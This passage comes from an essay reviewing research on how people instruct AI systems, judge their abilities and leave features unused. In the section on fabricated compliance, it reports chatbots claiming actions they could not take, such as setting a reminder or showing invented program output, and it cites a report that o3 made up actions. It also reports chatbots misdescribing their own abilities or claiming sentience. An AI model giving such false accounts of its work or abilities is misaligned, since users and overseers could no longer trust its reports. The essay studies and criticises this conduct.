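To examine the earlier loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

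Missing symptoms explain only part of the earlier loss. The models working alone had to answer a direct question about relevant conditions, but a participant might ask only what to do next. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards a narrow answer. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia," which weren't central to the case. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

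One pair of conversations shows how hard it can be to separate the two causes. Two participants with the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, which is fair, since the symptoms both people reported were alarming enough that GPT-4o should have asked how the headache began. But one participant also left out the sudden onset, and someone without medical training may not realise how important that detail is.

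The later loss had more to do with judging answers than with writing requests. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better at picking the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random. This is another example of the intentionality gap, because participants had no standard for judging the model's suggestions.

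The participants were given the symptoms in writing, so they didn't have to find words for an unfamiliar pain. Their omissions therefore suggest that people don't know what the system needs, more than that they can't express themselves. Low effort could also explain the omissions, because the participants earned £2.25 and weren't ill. A real patient would have more reason to be thorough, but might be frightened and would have to describe the pain without a script.

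### Would newer models do better?

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with people using 2026 models.

In the study, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so greater medical knowledge could add only about five points to that figure. They had much more room to improve on the course of action, which they got right only 56.3% of the time. A newer model might also offer fewer wrong conditions alongside the right one, which would make the participant's choice easier. It would still have to ask for the symptoms the participant left out.

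Doctors routinely help patients turn a vague concern into a usable statement of the problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between the two the "preformulation gap" and says that doctors have long closed it by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the one they eventually accepted.

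*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the models in the Oxford study had enough knowledge to ask for the missing facts, but that asking wasn't an objective of their training. Models are first trained to continue text, then rewarded for answers that people like. Neither stage directly teaches them to notice missing information. The argument is plausible, but it is too strong if it means that models never ask, since some participants added symptoms in reply to a model's question. Developers can also train models to ask more often.

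A recent test suggests that partial information is still a problem. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) reconstructs 500 medical cases in which the patient's information arrives a piece at a time. After each piece, the model must advise on what the patient should do now, and a program sorts its advice into one of four categories. The researchers scored 11 models with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to each category, with a maximum of 100. Without special instructions, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4. Brief instructions helped ten of them, but the best score was only 63.4.

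No live patients took part in that test, so it can't show how people would answer a model's questions or act on its advice. Simulating patients doesn't solve this problem. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and it struggled with different scenarios. A high score from a 2026 model with simulated patients would therefore be weak evidence that the public can use the model safely.

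### Copying a picture

In the medical study, it was hard to tell how much the model and the person each contributed to the result. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) separated the two contributions in a simpler task.

The researchers showed each of 1,893 participants a picture and asked them to reproduce it by writing prompts for an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the generator kept no memory of earlier attempts. They received $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top 20%. The researchers randomly assigned them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts. Participants didn't know which one they were using.

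To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and compared each with the target using CLIP, a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images have similar lists. People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a small difference of about 0.19 standard deviations.

The DALL-E 3 group had a better model, but they had also written different prompts after seeing what it could do. Their prompts were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, which suggests that the extra words carried real description. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran the prompts from each group on both models several weeks later. If *Q*(model, prompts) is the average score, the total gain is

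*Q*(D3, new) − *Q*(D2, old) = [*Q*(D3, old) − *Q*(D2, old)] + [*Q*(D3, new) − *Q*(D3, old)]

Here D2 and D3 are the two models, "old" means prompts by people using DALL-E 2, and "new" means prompts by people using DALL-E 3. The first bracket keeps the prompts the same and changes the model. The second keeps the model the same and changes the prompts. These are the scores relative to the old prompts on the old model:

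| Prompts written by people using | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

Giving the old prompts to the new model produced 0.0084 of the gain, or 51%, and the new prompts produced the rest. The evidence for the prompts' effect is weaker (p = 0.024, compared with p < 0.00000001 for the model's), so the 51% is a rough estimate.

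The split also depends on the order of the calculation. If it started with the new prompts and then upgraded the model, the model would account for 0.0144 of the 0.0164, or 88%, because the new prompts improved DALL-E 2's results only slightly. The researchers' order is more useful to a company upgrading its software, because staff will bring their old habits to the new model, and this order estimates how much of the benefit they would miss if they kept them.

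Random assignment makes this good evidence about the two explanations, because the two groups should have been equally good at describing a picture, and both could see the target. The DALL-E 3 users probably wrote fuller descriptions because they saw that the model could use the detail. The DALL-E 2 users could presumably have written more too, but they held back because of what they had learned about their system, and the extra detail would have gained them little.

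Participants at every level of performance seemed to benefit from adapting, and they learned by trial and error within a single session. They could do this because they saw each image next to the target and could tell at once what was missing, whereas someone asking about a headache has no target to compare the answer with.

Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 did not replace this learning. It removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because GPT-4 often added unwanted details or slightly changed the request. GPT-4 could not see the target image, and someone who just wanted an attractive picture might have welcomed its additions. Jahani and colleagues tested only one upgrade, in December 2023, and one kind of task, so the proportions may not hold for text or for current models.

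### Restocking a warehouse

The spreadsheet study introduced earlier, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, began by giving eight people a prototype agent and 15 minutes to work out what a food warehouse should order, and at what cost, given its stock and rate of sales. All eight used language models frequently, and six used spreadsheets every day, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their difficulties.

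Three people struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions. They tended to begin with broad requests that didn't state the assumptions, constraints or standards the agent should follow. The agent then made those decisions itself, and people often noticed only afterwards. For example, if some sales figures are missing, an agent might treat them as zero, leave out those products or estimate the numbers. Each choice could produce a different order, and the finished total wouldn't show which the agent had chosen.

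Participants were also often unsure what to check or how to improve the result. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to look at the work from another angle. One mentioned "unknown unknowns," and another wanted to browse other ways to do the task.

The researchers then built PISTA, an agent that lists the decisions it is about to make and lets the user change them. It works in steps, explains each one, and suggests questions and alternatives. The researchers compared it with a plain version of the same agent in a test with 16 people. Five participants said the help with specifying the task flagged problems they would have missed. Participants found slightly more problems per session with PISTA (2.12 compared with 1.75). They could also correct a single step with a prompt of about 13 words, while a new request to the plain agent took about 28.

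However, they completed about the same share of the work with PISTA (53%) as without it (50%). The sample was small, and the researchers chose tasks that a financial expert judged unambiguous. These left little room for an agent to help people decide what they wanted, so the test may have missed some of the benefit.

Both explanations apply here. Someone may know exactly how they want missing sales figures handled but not realize they need to tell the agent. Someone else may never have considered the question. Pointing out the decision would help both people, but the second would still have to make it.

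### Which explanation fits better

The medical and image studies mainly support the view that people don't know what the system needs. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) examined beginner programming students' prompts for generating code and found that the information in a prompt mattered more than its wording. A handful of prompts contained all the necessary facts and still failed. In one, a student used "planets" as the name of an input, but the model couldn't distinguish this from planets in general. Usually, though, getting students to include the missing facts would have helped more than teaching them technical vocabulary.

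This evidence is lopsided because the researchers usually decided what participants should achieve. They supplied the chef's personality, the patient's symptoms, the picture and the warehouse. Participants could still leave these details out of their requests, but they had few chances to show that they didn't know what they wanted. The nurse's difficulty with her toast would rarely appear in a study unless participants could bring their own tasks.

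Data from ordinary use partly avoids this problem. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* (2026) compares conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or an app, with conversations in which it didn't. Users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5 points) and give examples (13.4 points) in conversations that produced an artifact. People can evidently say more about what they want in some situations than in others, although those who ask for an app may differ from those who ask a quick question.

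The same users were less likely to point out missing context, by 5.2 points, or to check facts, by 3.7 points. These figures can't show whether the users had nothing to add or didn't realise that something was missing. To find out, a researcher could ask people to write a request for a task of their own, and then to fill in a list of details that the model could use. Those who filled it in easily hadn't known what the system needed, whereas those who struggled hadn't yet worked out what they wanted.

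## What users believe the system can do, and what it tells them

The archivist never asked a chatbot to read her baptism register because she believed no chatbot could. Before people word a request, they decide whether the system is worth asking. They judge by the answers they have already seen and what they know of human abilities, and sometimes they ask the system what it can do.

### Generalising from one answer

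Nobody can try a general-purpose model on every question before relying on it, so people try a few and generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function and write it as

*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*)

After seeing model *f*'s answer to one question, *x*′, a person has some belief, from 0 to 1, about how likely it is to answer another question, *x*, correctly. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem will probably expect it to do school arithmetic, but may draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

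How strong the belief needs to be before the person should use the model depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer costs α. Using the model then gains *b* − α(1 − *b*) on average, which is zero or more when

*b* ≥ α / (1 + α)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, α is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, as it might be for a question about a drug dose, the threshold is 99%.

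A more capable model can be less useful to people if they generalise wrongly from what they see it do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never get arithmetic wrong. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. She might correctly conclude that the limited model can only do arithmetic, ask it just those ten questions, and get ten right answers. After seeing the more capable model solve a multivariable problem, she might give it all thirty questions and get twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful to her (10 − 0 and 20 − 10). If a wrong answer does more harm than that, she is worse off with the more capable model.

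The researchers collected 18,972 judgements in an online survey to find out how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers used early results to pick pairs that were more likely to change estimates.

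They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would change their minds. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT correctly told them apart about 81% of the time. For random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, in line with a pattern in the survey.

For the last step, BERT's predictions stood in for people's beliefs. A model earned *b* for each question it got right and α(1 − *b*) for each one it got wrong, and the researchers scaled the total so that the maximum was 1. A high score therefore means that people would trust the model where it succeeds and doubt it where it fails. These are the scores of four of the eight models, by threshold:

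| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 did best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence that the ranking reverses is thin, though. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%, and at 99% all eight scores fell between 0.379 and 0.392, on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. By the paper's formula, scores near 0.38 at that threshold mean that people would give every model nearly the same chance of being right on questions it gets wrong, a little over 60% on average.

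GPT-4's lead at 50% doesn't show that people had a better idea of where it would fail, either. If they gave every question a 62% chance, a model that answered 75% of questions correctly would score 0.56 even if they had learned nothing about its weaknesses. The models are also old, and the beliefs in this step are based on a single earlier answer, whereas a regular user has seen hundreds. The arithmetic-and-calculus argument is sound, but it is still unclear how often real models cause this kind of harm.

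### Judging a model by what people find hard

In lab experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that one reason people generalise wrongly about AI is that they expect it to find the same tasks easy or hard as people do. A person who can't add two-digit numbers almost certainly can't do calculus, but a model can fail at tasks people find easy and still do well overall, so such a failure reveals less about its ability. A user who had seen GPT-4o fail to change "dog" to "cat", but had not seen it solve the 17-clue riddle, would probably have underestimated it.

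Other experiments have had similar results. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a study in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy" than when it made them on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible". Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes an earlier abstract of Dreyfuss and Raux's work, which includes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. When answers were equally uninformative, users lost more trust after those less like what they expected a human to say.

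Economists have started to call this unevenness "jagged" intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users can't tell where it is reliable. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) notes that users tend to decide that a language model either can or can't do something, which overlooks tasks that work on most days or with most photographs, but not all.

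### Requests for abilities a chatbot lacked

In experiments, researchers can measure beliefs by asking about them. To find mistaken beliefs in ordinary use, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025, since revised) searched WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, for their paper *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. The logs come from a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which anyone could use for free between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for sharing their chats. The chatbot accepted and returned only text, and it could not access the web, run code or remember earlier conversations, so any request that relied on one of these abilities was mistaken.

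The researchers used language models to search 11,429 English conversations containing Python code for requests that presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked. After duplicates and conversations with text in other languages were removed, 754 candidates remained. Manual checking found such a request in 450 of them.

| Presupposed ability | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages and other online sources | "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast" | 221 |
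| Working out sums and equations like a calculator | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" | 85 |
| Running code | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 84 |
| Producing pictures, plots, audio or video | "draw a picture for function gauss(0,1)" | 62 |
| Remembering earlier conversations | A request to repeat an instruction from before | 8 |
| Acting on the user's own computer | "copy the code to my clipboard" | 7 |
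| Knowing the latest version of some software | "Migrate ths code to the latest openai api" | 6 |
| Clearing the conversation on command | "clear" | 5 |

The counts add up to more than 450 because some conversations contained more than one type. They can't be turned into a rate of mistaken beliefs, because the screening will have missed some cases, which is why O'Brien and colleagues call their counts lower bounds, and because a request doesn't prove that the user believed the chatbot could fulfill it. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, and others seem to have pasted in a whole homework assignment without considering which parts it could do.

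Several of these expectations, such as web access, would be correct for many of today's chat products, but not all. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites studies in which users confused generating text with searching for it and misunderstood what each kind of memory in a product stores.

### From refusal to fabricated compliance

The chatbot's replies could have corrected these beliefs, but many did not. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of reply, which sometimes occurred in the same conversation:

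- The chatbot refused, for example by replying that it could not browse the internet.
- It did the task with a caveat. One user who wanted data from a web page got a program with a note that the details would depend on how the page was built.
- It did a different task, often by writing a Python program for the user to run when the user had wanted a number or a picture.
- It claimed to have done something it could not do. One user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot confirmed that it had set one.
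- It attempted the task without mentioning any limitation. It told one user that the Earth's effective temperature was about 0.6 kelvin (the usual answer is about 255), and the user went on to the next problem.

False claims could be elaborate. One user gave the chatbot eleven numbers and asked which added up to 389. It wrote a program to find out and displayed the program's supposed output. The two combinations it gave did add up to 389, but they included 6 and 14, which were not on the user's list.

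A search for phrases such as "I cannot" found an explicit refusal in only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). The share was 62.9% for pictures and other non-text output, 35.7% for running code, 25.9% for calculations and 25.3% for web access. One likely reason is that a text-only chatbot can produce a plausible summary of a page it hasn't seen more easily than it can fake a picture. The study's definitions also contributed to the difference. The researchers didn't count a request for a plot as mistaken if the user seemed happy to receive a program, which excluded many conversations without a refusal.

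Users also repeated web requests most often. Of the internet addresses with a web request, 18% had one in at least two conversations, compared with 10% for running code and 9% for calculations. All 62 requests for non-text output came from different addresses. Users may have learned to stop asking only when they could see that a request had failed. But those who got a clear refusal may instead have switched to another product, which would leave the same pattern in the logs. Addresses also correspond only roughly to individual people.

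### Asking which tools are connected

Users can ask a system what it can do. How far to trust the answer depends on the question, because a model uses different information to list its tools, predict whether it will succeed at a task, and describe its general abilities.

Questions about its tools should be the easiest for a model to answer. To let a model search the web, for example, a harness normally includes a description of the search tool in the model's input, and the model can answer from that text. The WildChat chatbot had no tools, so its input contained no such description, and its answers were unreliable. It asked one user to send two files as attachments, and when the user asked how, it replied that it couldn't receive files.

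Other systems had similar problems. O'Brien and colleagues cite an analysis of logs from Google's Bard, which sometimes described abilities it didn't have when users asked what it could do. They also cite a technical report on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which often made up actions it said it had taken for users. They conclude that companies should use something other than the conversation to tell users what a product can do.

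Users can also run a small test, provided the model can't guess the answer. One WildChat user linked to a well-known dataset of Titanic passengers, and the chatbot wrote code with the correct column names, presumably because they had appeared in its training data. Another linked to a more obscure weather dataset. The chatbot invented some of the column names, and when the code failed, it told the user to check the data. A link to a page published that morning would test web access better than a link to anything famous.

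### Asking a model to predict its own success

A model cannot learn from a tool description whether it will manage to fix a particular bug. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models could predict their own success on coding tasks. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them do the tasks.

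Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. For example, a model that estimates a 90% chance of success on every task it goes on to solve and 80% on every task it fails is overconfident, but a user who knew to trust only estimates above 85% could tell exactly which tasks it would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting which tasks they would solve. Claude models were the exception, improving on both measures as they became more capable.

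The researchers then offered models nine contracts in a row, each of which paid a dollar for solving a task and carried a dollar penalty for failing. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each attempt, the model saw whether it had succeeded. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at about the same rate and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had become more willing to turn down tasks it was less sure of, though no better at telling which ones it could solve.

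Working on a task didn't reliably improve models' predictions of whether they would succeed. In a test with 499 software repairs, ten models re-estimated their chances after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that didn't. A user who asks an agent halfway through a job whether it is going well may therefore get a less accurate answer than at the start.

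In the contract and short-task experiments, the researchers had to switch reasoning off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction. The most recent models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also now have successors. But *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency with a different method. Models had to choose between answering a question themselves and delegating it. They chose to answer more questions than they got right, and some hardly ever delegated.

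*Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that the models' ratings of their own ability and of the effort a task would take predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did. The difference was clearest for open-source models and harder tasks. The archivist might therefore learn more by asking the model how hard the page would be to read than by asking how confident it is.

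Human judgement can also be a better guide to a model's accuracy than the model's own confidence. *SciPredict* (2026) had models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models' confidence ratings didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but the models were more accurate on predictions that people rated as easier. This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's warning about projecting human difficulty onto AI, but both findings can hold if human difficulty is a fair guide within some kinds of task, such as predicting experiments, and a poor one for comparing different kinds, such as swapping words and solving riddles.

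### Asking what a system can do in general

"What can you do?" is the question newcomers are most likely to ask and the one a model has the least information to answer, partly because it has no record of its own training to consult. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* gives the example of asking Google's Gemini whether its training data included a particular book. According to the usual explanation, developers don't keep that data where the model can reach it, so Gemini has no more information about its own training data than about another company's. People can usually remember whether they have read a book, so it is easy to expect the same of a chatbot.

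Much of the text that a model might learn about chatbots from describes older ones. If the archivist asked a chatbot whether chatbots can read nineteenth-century German handwriting, the answer might be several years out of date, so she would do better to test it by uploading a page.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that asking a model to rate its skill from a description of a task was a comparatively unreliable way to predict its performance. Performance also varied widely between tasks based on the same dataset, so a model that was good at predicting one fact about a group of people could be bad at predicting another. Broad self-ratings would therefore be of limited use even if they were accurate. In extreme cases, self-descriptions can be plainly false. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through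 Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found that 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient.

### Why chat logs mostly show overestimates

All eight types of mistake that O'Brien and colleagues counted are overestimates of what a chatbot can do. People may underestimate chatbots just as often, but their requests wouldn't show it, because nobody types a request that they never thought of or have already ruled out. Suppose 1,000 people each have one task that a chatbot can do and one that it can't, and 30% of them are wrong about each task. Then 700 people ask for help with the feasible task and 300 don't, while 300 ask for help with the impossible one. A researcher who reads all 1,000 requests will find 300 overestimates and no underestimates, although the two mistakes are equally common.

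When users underestimate what a system can do, their behavior provides little evidence of it, if any. Someone who pastes in a whole article may not know that the product can open links, and someone who pastes in yesterday's conversation may not know that it keeps notes. But they may also want to control exactly what the model sees. Similarly, usage figures can show that people don't use a feature, but not whether they doubt it, dislike it or have never heard of it.

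Researchers choose the tasks in experiments, so they can detect both overestimates and underestimates of what a system can do, and they have found both. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* tended to overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites 2015 research in which people avoided an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

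The consequences of overestimating and underestimating a system differ as well. *The Scaling Paradox* also cites a finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate but twice as confident. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a worker who decides what to delegate to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who believes the figure is 70% may rely on the AI too much, while one who believes it is 60% does more of the work by hand. The pessimistic worker misses some of the AI's benefit but is less likely to delegate work better done by hand.

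Underestimates of a system probably last longer than overestimates. People who overestimate a system will try it and may notice when it fails, as most of those who asked for pictures presumably did. Under Vafa and colleagues' rule, someone whose belief falls below the threshold stops using the model for that kind of task, so they never see the successes that might change their mind. Their belief can also become outdated as products change. A WildChat user who learned in 2023 that the chatbot couldn't open links was right at the time, but many products now can, and a user who still holds that belief has no reason to paste in another link.

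## Features that users never try

An archivist who doesn't know that a chat system can transcribe registers looks the same in the company's usage figures as a colleague who has none to transcribe, isn't allowed to upload them, or has decided that correcting the system's mistakes takes longer than typing. Anyone who wants to treat unused features as undiscovered has to rule out these other reasons.

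### The overhang in OpenAI's figures

In January 2026, OpenAI based a policy argument on this kind of low use. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* defines capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical user does with them, and offers to help governments close it. Other writers use the term more broadly. Mimsical's newsletter *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* applies it to abilities of current models that people haven't discovered yet. The features OpenAI counted should be easier to find than those abilities, because OpenAI built the features and can list them.

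Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, OpenAI found that a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text in which a model works through a request before it replies.

This ratio compares one user with another, not with what the tool can do, so it doesn't measure the overhang as OpenAI defined it. If every subscriber used twice as much reasoning, the ratio would still be seven. It would also stay at seven if OpenAI released a far better model and nobody changed their habits, although the overhang would have grown. OpenAI concedes that this makes the ratio an imperfect proxy. It argues that the true gap is larger, since its own employees use 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus subscriber, but people who build AI are an odd standard for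 everyone else.

Reasoning tokens also measure how much work a model does rather than how useful its answer is. A model can use thousands of them on a riddle and very few on a short answer that saves someone a day's work.

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports how many people have never used a given feature of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that employers buy and administer.

| Feature never used | Monthly active users | Daily active users |
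|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 19% | 3% |
| Reasoning | 14% | 1% |
| Search | 12% | 1% |

The January report repeated only the monthly figures, but in the daily figures, nearly everyone who opens the product every day has tried each feature. Occasional users have had fewer chances to come across data analysis, but they may also use the product less because they have little work for it to do.

### Reasons other than ignorance

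The German technology site heise online makes a similar objection in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, pointing out that the 19% may work in fields where they have no data to analyse. It adds that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI, and that the company's figures don't show that more reasoning makes anyone more productive.

One of OpenAI's figures partly addresses the first point. Among workers in data analysis, those at the 95th percentile used the data-analysis tool 16 times as much as the median worker. Presumably few people in that job lack data, but those who use the tool less may well do their analysis in other software, which OpenAI's logs wouldn't show.

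The evidence that trying more features makes people more productive is weaker. In OpenAI's survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, people who used ChatGPT for about seven types of task reported saving five times as much time as people who used it for about four. Trying more features may save time, but people whose work suits ChatGPT would also use it for more tasks and save more time, even if nobody had told them about a feature.

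People who know about a feature may still use it little because of its cost. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) found that paying users chose Opus, the company's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Anthropic suggests that some people use a cheaper model for simple tasks to avoid reaching their usage limits. Token counts alone make these subscribers hard to distinguish from those who have never noticed the menu of models.

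The figures can also overstate what users know. If a product turns on reasoning or search automatically, the logs record the software's selection rather than the user's, and a person can use a feature for months without knowing it exists.

Researchers can use surveys to ask about distrust and employers' rules, which logs can't reveal. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024. Almost all had heard of ChatGPT, and 41% had used it for work. Among workers who believed it could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it for that task within two weeks. Among those who had never used ChatGPT, the figure was 3.3%.

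When Humlum and Vestergaard asked why, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted use. (People could give several reasons.) Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Restrictions mattered more to financial advisers and lawyers, who handle sensitive information, while some journalists and teachers avoided ChatGPT because it made their work less enjoyable.

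"I need training" is the answer closest to ignorance, but it mostly reflects an instruction gap, because these people had already named a task they thought the tool could speed up. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some may also have meant they were reluctant to try, since ChatGPT requires no special technical training. Women gave this reason more often than men, but according to Chicago Booth, Humlum's business school, men were more likely to sign up for information on using ChatGPT in their jobs.

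Comparing men and women helps test the ignorance explanation. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. But both groups thought it could halve the time needed for about 37% of their job tasks, so the difference in use can't be due to a difference in how useful they thought it was.

Encouragement from employers seems to greatly affect whether workers adopt generative AI. TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* describes a later study by the same two economists, covering about 25,000 Danish workers. Adoption was 47% without encouragement and 83% with it. The study didn't assign encouragement at random, though, and employers may encourage AI most where the work suits it. Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their work time, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Customers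 in OpenAI's survey reported saving 40 to 60 minutes for each day they used ChatGPT. If the Danish figure is more accurate for most jobs, many people who leave features untried are losing very little.

### Companies with the same models

By mid-2026, OpenAI was reporting a much larger gap between companies. Its *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user, or how much text and code the models produce for each person. It calls the top 10% "frontier" firms and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical" firms. Frontier firms produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many by June.

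OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blames such gaps largely on how people work. In Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he says employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as looking something up, or too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem. His description of the capability gap is fair, but the token figures are poor evidence for it.

Much of the increase probably comes from agents. By June, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT among these customers. If employees at two firms each get 10,000 tokens a month from chatting, and one also gives an agent a long job that takes 73,000 tokens, that employee has used 8.3 times as many tokens as the other by trying one more feature. The token count doesn't show whether the job was worth doing. OpenAI accepts that tokens are an imperfect measure of business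 value, and Chatterji told Capelouto (2026), in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*, that measuring the return on AI spending is "frankly difficult to do."

*Introducing B2B Signals*, which reports an older OpenAI series, put the gap at 3.5 times, up from 2 times in April 2025, and attributed only 36% of the gap to the number of messages. That series measured "intelligence" per worker, so it doesn't form a single trend with the newer one.

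Plugins connect an agent to a company's data and tools, and skills are reusable sets of instructions. Even at frontier firms, only 21% of active users used plugins in a given week, and 19% used skills. At typical firms, the shares were 9% and 3%. At OpenAI itself, 95% used plugins.

An employee can't use a plugin for the company's customer records until the company agrees to connect those records. A bank that is still deciding what an agent may read will have low plugin use even if its staff know what the plugins can do.

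Usage also varies by role. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that six months after a company adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives. Stricter rules for executives are unlikely to explain the gap. Executives may know less about the tool, or they may have fewer documents to write and more people to write them. The message count is consistent with either explanation.

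### Telling people what a tool can do

The Danish survey included a trial that tested whether ignorance keeps people from using ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard showed a random group of participants expert assessments of how much time ChatGPT could save on tasks in their own occupation. The assessments changed what participants believed, and the change persisted in a second survey two weeks later. But the assessments had little effect on participants' plans to use ChatGPT and none on whether they used it in those two weeks.

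The result is evidence against the idea that people would use the tool if only they knew how much time it saved. It is weaker evidence about someone in the nurse's position, because an expert's rating of a task doesn't show anyone what to type or what a good answer looks like, and it can't lift an employer's ban. The time savings people expected were also only weakly correlated with their past use (0.19), so even a large change in belief might have had a small effect on behaviour.

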